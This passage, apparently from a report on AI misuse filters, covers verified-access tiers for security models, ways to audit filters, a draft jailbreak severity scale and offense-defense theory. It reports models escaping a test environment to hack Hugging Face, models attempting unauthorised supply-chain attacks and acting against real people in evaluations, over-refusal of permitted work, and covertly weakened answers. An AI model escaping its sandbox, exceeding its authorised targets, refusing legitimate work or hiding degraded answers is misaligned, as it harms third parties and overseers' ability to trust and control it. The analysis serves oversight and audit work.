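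In a second example, the user asked the model to try the demonstration on a live system at a given address. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered to help check systems that the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to do this and tested it on a local practice service. In the published answer, it did not ask who owned the address. OpenAI writes that broader access will require more confidence in who is using the model, what they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. An identity check mostly covers the first of these, because a security professional with a clean record can still use a tool on somebody else's server.

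### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

In August, OpenAI reorganised this access into two tiers of Daybreak, its suite of security products. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models without the system-level safeguards that screen security requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. For both tiers, OpenAI relies on identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved use and legal attestations. Since September 1, it has also required individual members to use a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful.

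The tiers have since moved apart. By late November, OpenAI gave access as follows:

| Models | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
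| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

A defender with only Blue therefore gets no extra help from GPT-6.2 Astra. In August OpenAI announced both tiers for individuals and organisations, but it no longer takes applications for Red from individuals, though it has made some exceptions. The looser safeguards are off by default, so approved users have to switch them on.

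GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, has the tightest entry requirements. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that OpenAI is offering it to a limited number of Red customers, with extra identity and account checks. The model also checks in with OpenAI more often when someone requests high-risk work. Organisations using it through OpenAI's API must connect from an approved network address. In May, the top level offered a model that refused less but was hardly more capable. Johnson quotes OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber beats GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, so a wrongly approved customer now gets a more capable model as well as fewer refusals.

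### What the 95% completion rate measures

OpenAI created a test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate to show how much less often GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses requests. The requests involve tasks such as combining several exploits, bypassing a login, or gaining more control of a computer than an account should allow.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
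| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* interprets the increase as a change in compliance rather than intelligence, which seems right. The test measures how willing a model is to do one kind of work. It has no comparison group of requests that the model should refuse, so it can't show whether any of these models can tell a good request from a bad one. A model that helped everyone, including extortionists, would score 100%. The missing 5% isn't evidence of judgement either, because OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.6-Cyber left the most dangerous requests unfinished or a random few.

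The small gap between the first two rows is more informative. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards, yet GPT-5.6 Sol still completed only 2.0% of the requests, so the main model's training must account for almost all the remaining refusals. Blue is meant for work such as incident response and patch validation, which this test largely leaves out, so the low completion rate doesn't mean Blue is useless.

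Both models in the last two rows are in the Red tier, so the tier doesn't explain the gap between them. OpenAI says it was responding to security researchers whose requests GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing. OpenAI also shows how four combinations of model and access handled one request, for a program that gets around a Mac's protection for stored passwords and unlocks browser cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused both with and without Blue access, GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, and GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

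A hired tester might need such a program to show a client what an intruder could take. A thief would want it too, because stolen cookies can sometimes let someone into an account without a password. In May, OpenAI listed credential theft among the uses its safeguards still blocked for approved defenders. If GPT-5.6-Cyber will write the program for anyone with access, most of the protection has to come from deciding who gets access and from monitoring afterwards.

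A model that refuses fewer requests isn't always more useful. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in one of OpenAI's tests of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter reports. A defender who mainly wants to find flaws might lose little by staying in Blue.

### Anthropic's partners and vetted professionals

At first, Anthropic itself chose which organisations got access. Under Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in early April and extended the project to about 150 more organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the new organisations included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and that each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

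Choosing partners by the importance of their software has a clear advantage because B in the earlier formula, the harm done by refusing an honest user, is very large for a company whose code runs on millions of computers. The partners are also few enough for Anthropic to know individually, but most of the world's security staff work for other organizations.

Until October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one tier and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers and added Mythos 5.1, so a security team can now apply for a Mythos model without an invitation to Glasswing. The program is open to customers on paid plans.

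Verification mainly changes how ambiguous work is treated. Under an earlier version of the rules, Anthropic let verified users unlock high-risk dual-use work such as exploit development, but an ordinary application could not unlock ransomware or mass data theft. This is sensible because the content of a request is enough to decide extreme cases, while the user's identity matters most when the content is ambiguous.

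Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude blocked one morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon. This speed helps defenders with urgent problems, but a few hours leave little time to investigate the applicant.

Anthropic's counterpart for biology is the Life Sciences Verification Program, intended for professional researchers whose work the public models' filters would block. OpenAI has a similar Life Science Research Special Access Program for selected institutions that have service agreements with it, and it considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access.

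Checking an institution makes more sense in biology than in computer security, because dangerous biological work usually needs a laboratory, and a laboratory has managers, safety staff and records. But biosafety controls mostly prevent accidents and theft. A state weapons laboratory could have excellent controls, since it would also need to protect its staff and secure its pathogens.

### What a verified identity leaves open

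Identity is still useful evidence of purpose. A person who works on a bank's security team has an obvious reason to ask about breaking into banks, and most criminals can't get that job. Asking for a real name should also deter some attackers, even if it reveals nothing about their plans, because it makes a later investigation much easier.

The evidence is weaker if someone else is using the account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 honest people have verified accounts and thieves take over 10 of them. The thieves control only 0.1% of the accounts, but if each sends 50 times as many requests as an ordinary member, they send about 5% of all requests. By the earlier formula, that would justify blocking the whole group if helping an attacker were more than about 20 times as bad as refusing a defender. Hardware keys reduce thefts. Monitoring can also help, because a sudden 50-fold increase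 in an account's requests is easy to notice, although a patient thief would send fewer.

Shared access causes a similar problem, even when nothing is stolen. The platform used by the chikungunya scientists served dozens of researchers, and a check on the platform's owner would have revealed little about them. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members to resell access or pass it on to customers, but exempts approved partners. The Next Web reports that IBM, CrowdStrike and several others can put the models into their own security products and services. OpenAI depends partly on those companies to know who their customers are.

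Someone who gives their real identity can also be working for a harmful programme. The Biopreparat scientists who didn't know the aim of their work would have passed a check of their names, qualifications and employer, and they could have signed a statement of peaceful purpose in good faith. To catch a case like this, the developer would need to know about the programme, and an intelligence agency is more likely to know than an AI company. The scientists Anthropic banned in September without accusing them of anything raise the same difficulty.

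Checking the user also doesn't guarantee how the model will behave. In summer 2026, without anyone impersonating a defender, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test environment and hacked into part of Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI models and code. Johnson reports that OpenAI then trained GPT-6 Cyber in a simulation of the incident, to make it better at following instructions about what it may and may not touch. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, who argues that the controls that matter are in the customer's own systems, which can limit what an agent can reach. OpenAI similarly recommends that customers isolate these agents from sensitive systems and the open internet.

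### Defenders who don't get in

Goller also says that Hugging Face's staff could not use frontier models while responding to the attack, a gap that Daybreak Blue has since closed. The staff were plainly defenders, and they needed help against an intrusion by one of the leading developers' own models. An organisation that applies for verified access only after an attack has begun may get it too late.

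Other defenders may never get the strongest tools. Students under 18 can't join Daybreak as individuals, and older students can apply only for Blue. An independent researcher who wants GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals has to work for an organisation that has Red. Many of these people are honest, so excluding them makes the group with access safer only if individual applicants are more often attackers, or harder to check, than companies. OpenAI may have evidence of this, but it hasn't published any with the rule.

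OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. This is a reasonable way to ration a scarce tool, since helping a company that protects thousands of others does more good than helping one small office. But that ability isn't evidence of honesty, and the criterion will tend to favour large security companies over a town's only IT technician.

Defenders outside the United States depend on governments as well as developers for access. SiliconANGLE reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency got access through Glasswing. But the US export order in June cut off Mythos 5 even for partners that Anthropic had vetted, and US organisations regained access first.

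OpenAI has responded to the charge of exclusion partly with money. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services in the United States and abroad. This should help hospitals and water companies that could pass the checks but can't afford the product or don't know how to use it, though it won't help anyone the rules exclude.

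Another reply is to automate verification. OpenAI presents objective identity checks as a way to give many people access without deciding arbitrarily who deserves it, according to *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*, another summary of its plans. A machine can compare a face with a passport thousands of times a day, and the result doesn't depend on whether the applicant works for a famous company. However, the comparison establishes only that the applicant is a real person with a real passport. To learn whether that person does security work, and for whom, OpenAI has to ask for information that large organisations can supply more easily. Checks that reveal more about an applicant's purpose are therefore likely to exclude more small defenders.

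Both companies also rely on enforcement after approval. OpenAI restricts members to systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. It often can't verify that permission from a prompt, so the rule is probably most useful as grounds for closing an account later. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a user it suspects of a violation. Monitoring corrects some of the entry check's mistakes, because an approved user who starts attacking strangers' systems may leave a record, but the model may already have helped by then.

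Monitoring also requires the developer to see work that defenders would rather keep private, such as a list of unfixed flaws. In late October, OpenAI told members that from the end of November it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even for members who had opted out of sharing. Some objected that their work could train a competitor to their businesses, Johnson reports. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, said afterwards that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. A defender who doesn't trust that assurance can leave the programme, but then has to work with the standard safeguards or use another developer's model.

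## How the judgement can be audited

Daybreak members can't look inside OpenAI to check its assurance about training data. Outsiders can't check most claims about misuse filters either, because the developer usually writes the test, runs it and decides which numbers to publish. An audit gives at least part of that work to someone else.

### A test with 200 requests

Suppose auditors collect 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones, and experts label them all before anyone runs the filter. The auditors then reword every request without changing what it asks for and run the filter again. Four invented filters might score like this:

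| Filter | Harmful requests blocked (of 100) | Benign requests blocked (of 100) | Youden's J | Same decision after rewording (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Allows everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Looks for alarming words | 70 | 40 | 0.30 | 120 |
| Judges content fairly well | 90 | 5 | 0.85 | 190 |

A filter that blocks every request scores perfectly on stopping harmful requests and on consistency. Its failure shows up only in the share of benign requests it blocks and in J, which subtracts that share from the share of harmful requests blocked. For the August update to its biology filter, by contrast, Anthropic reported far fewer fallbacks but not the share of harmful requests the filter missed.

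To test consistency, auditors need more than reworded requests. They also need pairs of requests that differ by a few words but should get different decisions, such as explaining a flaw and exploiting it. A filter that blocks everything fails on every such pair. Pairs that differ only in the stated purpose are harder to score, because Linder and colleagues would want the decision to stay the same, while Anthropic wants a refusal whenever a user admits to malicious intent. Auditors therefore have to know the developer's policy before they can count a changed decision as a mistake.

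A test of this size is also too small to measure the low false-positive rates that developers now report. If the best filter in the table blocks 5 of 100 benign requests, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. A filter with a true rate of 0.1% would have about a 90% chance of blocking none of the 100, but a filter with a true rate of 1% would still have about a 37% chance. In the earlier example of a million requests, the difference between those two rates meant about 9,000 extra blocked requests. To tell two such filters apart, auditors would need many thousands of benign requests that resemble real use, and the developer holds the best collection of those.

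The reliability of the experts' labels also limits what the test can show. If the experts mistakenly put five harmful requests in the benign set, a perfect filter would appear to have a 5% false-positive rate. Two experts who disagreed as often as those in Saebo and colleagues' study would split on about 35 of the 200 requests. Dropping those 35 would make the test easier by removing the requests that filters are most likely to misclassify, and settling them by majority vote would hide the disagreement. It would be better to publish the rate of agreement and report results for the contested requests separately.

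Some blocked users still get a good answer from the fallback model, so counting blocks doesn't measure the harm to legitimate work. Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful tasks, therefore published two sets of scores for Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, one set included the fallback answers from Opus 4.8 and the other counted every refusal as a failure. The difference between them shows how much the fallback answers raised the scores. Vals AI also reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the evaluators found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, sometimes switching to Opus 4.8 partway through.

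These results go out of date quickly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" in June, the filter sent the question to a weaker model. By the time the article came out, Fable 5 answered normally. The anonymous *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* warns that Anthropic can retune the filter without changing the model, so an audit should be dated and repeated after each change.

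### What auditors can't label

The text of a request like the codebase scan doesn't reveal who sent it, so an expert who labels it "benign" is judging only the request, not the sender. Auditors can therefore determine fairly well whether a filter follows its written rules, but they have much more trouble determining what share of real attackers it stops.

Auditors could test the judgement on people whose purpose they already know, such as the students in the cyber defence competition. Finding a comparable group of attackers is harder. Hired testers can act as attackers, but they may be more skilled than most criminals, or less persistent than a state agency with months to spend.

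The other source is real abuse that investigators have confirmed, which is biased because it includes only the attackers they caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 attackers use a model and investigators identify 40 of them. The filter blocked 36 of those 40, but only 12 of the 60 who escaped notice. An audit based on the confirmed cases would give a miss rate of 10%, when the true rate is 52%. If the filter and the investigators rely on the same clues, such an audit will usually underestimate the miss rate.

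Auditors could avoid part of the problem by limiting themselves to claims they can check, such as "the filter blocked 90% of requests that its rules prohibit." They usually can't check whether it stopped 90% of attackers. The narrower claim doesn't establish whether the rules prohibit the right things, which outsiders can debate only if the developer publishes the rules in enough detail.

### Grading a jailbreak

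Auditors who find a way past a filter also have to judge how serious it is. In June, neither Anthropic nor the US government had an agreed method for this. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Days later, another reported jailbreak led to the export order that took the model offline. Software security has for years used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to rate how serious flaws are, and Anthropic began drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

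The draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Testers score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The output speeds up even expert attackers |
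| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many kinds of target or task |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The four scores add up to a provisional level, which Anthropic may raise at its discretion but not lower. It might raise the level if one output is dangerous enough by itself, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with others.

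A capability gain score of zero ends the process and puts the jailbreak at CJS-0. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have a high capability gain and get a more serious level. The same jailbreak producing the same output today would have zero capability gain and be rated CJS-0, even if it were public and worked every time.

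The December 2021 case also shows why the scale needs discretion. If the technique could find only Log4Shell, it would score zero for breadth and its total would stay low. Yet Anthropic lists a critical, hard-to-find flaw in software used worldwide as one of the reasons for raising a level. Adding the scores can produce other odd results. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and zero on everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on every axis, though most defenders would probably worry much more about the first.

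The floor stops a developer from lowering an embarrassing rating after the scoring is finished. It gives less protection during the scoring, because the scorer must decide which tools to compare the model with and how many attempts to allow them. Anthropic found that weaker models could match what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, which would put that jailbreak at or near CJS-0, but a scorer who counted attempts might rate it higher.

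Using other models as the baseline could also lower standards across the industry. If three companies release equally capable models with equally weak filters, a jailbreak of one adds little to what attackers can already get from the other two. Each company could then grade its own jailbreak as minor, even though attackers would be much better off than before any of the three models came out.

The draft scale also covers only jailbreaks, and nobody has proposed a comparable scale for wrongful blocks. A filter that stops hospital staff from investigating an intrusion could do more damage than many minor jailbreaks.

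### Who checks the filters now

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has had some of the best access. It and the UK's AI Security Institute each tested several versions of the constitutional classifiers before Anthropic released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. CAISI also tested Fable 5's filters in June. The public has Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion from that test, but no error rates or description of the requests CAISI used.

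The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, says that in August Congress began asking why. The center has no permanent leader and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

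Some critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings the industry dislikes. Others think the closer connection could bring the center more influence and money. Outsiders could more easily judge who is right if the center published its results again.

The UK's AI Security Institute publishes more. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025) says that the institute could bypass the safeguards on every system it had tested, but that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. In 2026, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had given them, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK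 cyber evaluation*.

The institute sensibly keeps the working details of such jailbreaks private. A more important gap is that these results measure only how well a filter resists attack, so a filter that blocked all security work would score just as well or better. OpenAI also supplied the malicious requests, and a developer that chooses the test requests may leave out uses it hasn't thought of.

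Many of the institute's other reports don't test filters. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI switched off the model's cyber classifiers to see what it would attempt by itself. In simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. This is useful evidence about the model, but it doesn't show how many of those attacks the classifiers would have stopped.

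Testing without filters can be dangerous. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations in August after AI agents in one test went beyond their task and acted against real people. By October 1, it had tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The institute may also be losing early access to new models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes a Politico report that the White House asked both companies not to share their September models with the British testers until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. If so, a center that no longer publishes its reports gets new models before the institute, which still does.

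Developers also pay outsiders to attack their filters. In June, after its bug bounty and other tests, Anthropic concluded that breaking Fable 5's cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It has published the hours spent on testing and reported that nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak, which is informative but isn't a miss rate. Anthropic then opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security problems, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 for it to review. Its announcements don't commit it to publishing the submissions.

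These schemes reward people for finding harmful requests that get through the filter. A developer could also pay defenders for documented cases where the filter blocked legitimate work, and publish the totals for both kinds of error.

Anthropic has recently brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture and given them what it calls "employee-like access" to its models, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Evaluators with such access could examine real traffic and internal error rates, which no outside tester can see. The public will benefit mainly if the evaluators can publish unfavourable findings without the company's permission.

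### Recent tests that measure both errors

A few evaluations from the second half of 2026 report both needless refusals and harmful answers. The newest is the November report on Beam, whose results on SecureBio's biology benchmark give a J of about 0.62. GPT-6 Astra's results on SecureBio's prompts give about 0.78. The two tests may not have used identical requests or settings, so the gap between the scores is only suggestive.

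Beam's report also illustrates the sample-size problem. Beam got about four of the 144 benign requests wrong. The best of the other 12 models got none wrong, and chance could easily explain that difference. The benchmark can therefore show that none of the 13 models refuses benign biology questions very often, but it can't show which refuses them least. The high-risk half of the test has more requests and larger differences, so it is better for comparing models.

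In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and had one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models. Those are the right two rates to measure, but they come from tests of Anthropic's general usage policy, along with subjects such as user wellbeing and child safety. A model can do very well on those tests while a separate cybersecurity classifier blocks many defenders.

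CyberDualEval provides the clearest recent evidence in cybersecurity, because Saebo and colleagues gave models safer and riskier requests about the same flaws and published how often their experts agreed. They tested models but did not ask real defenders how refusals hindered their work. Getting all the measurements in this section for one current filter would require combining several studies that used different requests and different versions of the filter.

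### Anthropic's pause on new releases

On November 30, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei, as quoted by Johnson, wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" and that the pause had delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

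In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate decision to delay training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, and news coverage sometimes treated the two decisions as one. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the training delay is meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that it doesn't affect the availability of current models. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

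In June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter instead of waiting for a more precise one, but in November it chose to pause the release of its new models. Perhaps a filter broad enough to make them safe would have blocked so much that few people would want to use them, or the classifiers missed too many harmful requests even with a wide safety margin. The passage explaining the pause gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell which problem Anthropic found or how much improvement would be enough.

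The decision to pause is still some evidence that Anthropic's internal testing can produce results the company doesn't want. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months and was moving more than 100 others. It also reports growing criticism from safety researchers and a rise of about 7% in Anthropic's share price after the announcement. A company under that sort of pressure has reasons to appear cautious, which is a good argument for having outsiders check the classifiers before the pause ends.

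Amodei seems to support auditing in principle. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists testing and auditing among five principles for a US law on frontier AI. He wants "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations that they license, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). For now, US oversight is mostly voluntary. In September, President Trump asked the leading companies to police themselves under a safety pact, and ABC News reported in November that the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor them.

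### Telling users when a filter intervenes

Users can help check a filter only if they know when it has acted. When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever its classifiers sent a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation to Opus 4.8, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. But for requests about building advanced AI models, Fable 5 would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user.

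Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the angry response from AI researchers and policy experts, including some who usually side with the company. Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and decided to make the restriction visible. When users ask for this kind of help, the system now visibly falls back to Opus 4.8.

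*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's reason for hiding the restriction. The company said it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly, with very few false positives. Visible safeguards let honest users know why a request was blocked, but they are easier to work around, so Anthropic expected to block more harmless requests to keep them robust.

Nobody outside the company could have tested that account while the safeguards stayed hidden. A researcher who got a weakened answer would probably have blamed the model or their own question, and not complained. The lack of complaints would have looked like a very low false-positive rate. Hidden safeguards also mislead benchmark testers, who may record a deliberately weakened answer as the best the model can do.

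A notice also has to reach the person who needs it. On Agents' Last Exam, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log entry and not in the response, so someone running an agent overnight could easily miss it. A useful notice would appear with the answer and give the general category that triggered the filter. The developer could tell only auditors exactly which detail triggered it.

Anthropic lets users report a mistaken block through a feedback command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down on the fallback answer or an appeal form. If it published how many of these reports it receives and how many it accepts, outsiders could at least see whether wrongful blocks were becoming more or less common. The figures would undercount wrongful blocks, because many people will reword the request or switch to another model instead of reporting the block.

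## Where the distinction breaks down

Diplomats faced this problem in the disarmament talks between the two world wars, where governments spent much of their time trying to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones so that they could ban the offensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought this was hopeless, because a weapon is one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at". France's representative agreed and said the only way to tell was to look into each country's intentions. John Simon, the British foreign secretary, answered that some weapons were clearly on one side even if people couldn't draw an exact line.

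In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) retells this exchange and reaches a conclusion close to Simon's. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. If defensive forces looked different from offensive ones, the dilemma would almost disappear. A peaceful state could arm without frightening anyone, and a state that bought offensive weapons would give its neighbours warning. Similarly, if defensive requests looked different from offensive ones, an AI developer could answer every defensive request without knowing who had sent it.

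Jervis proposes that a weapon is purely defensive if it can keep an enemy out of your territory but can't enter theirs. Fortifications, fixed guns and warning systems come close to meeting this test. The distinction has a rough equivalent in software, where a patch protects only the computers it is installed on, while an exploit works on any computer that has the flaw.

Many weapons fail this test and still help defenders, so Jervis also asks who would need a weapon if the other side had none. French tanks, used properly, could have stopped the German invasion in 1940. But France needed tanks only because Germany had them, whereas Germany needed them to break through the French lines whether or not France had any. Similarly, a defender wants exploits mainly because attackers might have them, while an attacker wants them regardless.

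Later critics mostly agreed with Madariaga. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001) lists their main arguments, including that nobody can sort weapons into offensive and defensive classes and that governments misjudge whether offense or defense has the advantage. According to a book review from Air University, one critic, Keir Lieber, considers judgements about whether a weapon's use is offensive or defensive subjective and inaccurate.

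Lynn-Jones replied to the critics in 1995 and repeated his main point in 2001. He accepts that weapons are often difficult to classify, though he thinks a few are nearly unambiguous, such as bridging equipment, which mainly helps an army cross rivers inside enemy territory. But he says the theory depends only on the balance between offence and defence, not on classifying weapons. He defines that balance as how much an attacker must spend to offset a defender's spending.

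I think this reply works. It replaces the question of what a thing is with the question of what happens when both sides have it, which is the net effect that developers care about. The drawback is that a filter can't determine the net effect by reading a request, just as nobody can determine it by inspecting a tank.

### Why a shield can help an attacker

Even a purely defensive system can be dangerous, because fear of retaliation helps deter attacks. Suppose a government would gain 10 units from an attack but lose 30 to retaliation, so it has no reason to attack. If it then builds a defence that stops 80% of the retaliation, its loss falls to 6 and the attack becomes worthwhile.

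Jervis gives real cases of defences that helped the offence. Hitler built a line of forts, as France did. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once the forts were built, countries in Central Europe would realise that France could no longer enter Germany, and would change their foreign policies. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences covering the battlefield, although anti-aircraft weapons seem defensive because they have to wait for the enemy to come to them. Jervis also counts the treaty that limited missile defences among the rare agreements to restrict weapons that are useful for attacking.

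He also points out that criminals can wear bulletproof vests. A gang that extorts money online has servers to protect and might ask an AI model to help secure them. The request would pass any test of technical content. Refusing everyone who asks how to secure a server would still be absurd, because nearly all of them are honest and the gang could find most of the same help in a manual. The shield problem matters more when the protection is rare and strong, and when only one side has it.

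This breakdown also limits what anyone can infer from peaceful behaviour. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) describes a long-running disagreement over whether a state's choice of forces can reveal its intentions. Pessimists think it can't, because an aggressor has good reason to hide its plans. An attacker could similarly ask an AI system harmless security questions for months to build a reassuring record.

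### Four ways the label fails

Defensive work sometimes includes the harmful act itself. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, calls penetration testing, which consists of controlled attacks on one's own systems, one of the best ways to protect a computer system. A developer can't remove the attack from a penetration test and keep the protection. Similarly, makers of live vaccines must grow the pathogen. Slayton concludes from the overlap in skills that governments can stay ready for cyber offence by practising defence. This is a concern for AI companies, because it suggests that a model trained only to defend systems would probably also learn a good deal about breaking into them.

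Requests that are harmless on their own can also form a harmful project, as in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, so an AI system can classify every request correctly and still misclassify the project.

A capability's classification can become outdated as other tools improve. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a capability considered advanced today may later become common defensive practice, as finding Log4Shell did once every scanner could detect it. A defense can also become ineffective as weapons improve, even if the defense itself stays the same. Jervis quotes a historian's account of how old fortresses lost their power to resist as firearms spread at the end of the fifteenth century.

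Finally, the distinction can break down because of timing. When someone discloses a software flaw, defenders can patch it and attackers can exploit it, so the effect depends on who acts first. Suppose 1,000 organisations use the software, and each week half of those still exposed install the patch. If attackers need four weeks to write a working exploit, about 63 organisations are still exposed by then. If an AI model cuts that time to one week, 500 are exposed. But if AI also speeds up the defenders, so that half of those still exposed install the patch each day, only about eight remain exposed after a week.

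The published information is the same in all three cases, so reading it cannot reveal whether publication was defensive. At least one developer has written timing into its rules. The Forum reports that a model reaches one of Meta's danger thresholds if it can find and reliably exploit critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them". A model could cross that threshold without improving if defenders became slower.

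### When more effort on both sides helps defenders

AI models let attackers and defenders search for far more flaws than they could before. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance can change even if both sides double their effort, because the ratio of spending an attacker needs to win usually depends on how much the two sides spend. Under the standard definition of the balance, that ratio is fixed. They quote Lynn-Jones's example from 1995, in which an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, giving a balance of 3:1. That implies that $6 million would just beat $2 million.

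Their simplest case is a wall along a border. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half the border, so doubling the spending to cover all of it gives much more than twice the protection. In 1940, Germany avoided much of France's Maginot Line by going through Belgium, which the line didn't cover. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed the gap, and the extra spending would then have helped the defender.

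For software, Garfinkel and Dafoe imagine a system with N flaws. The attacker and the defender search separately, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If the attacker spends A and the defender spends D, with neither more than N, the attacker can expect to keep:

A × (N − D) / N

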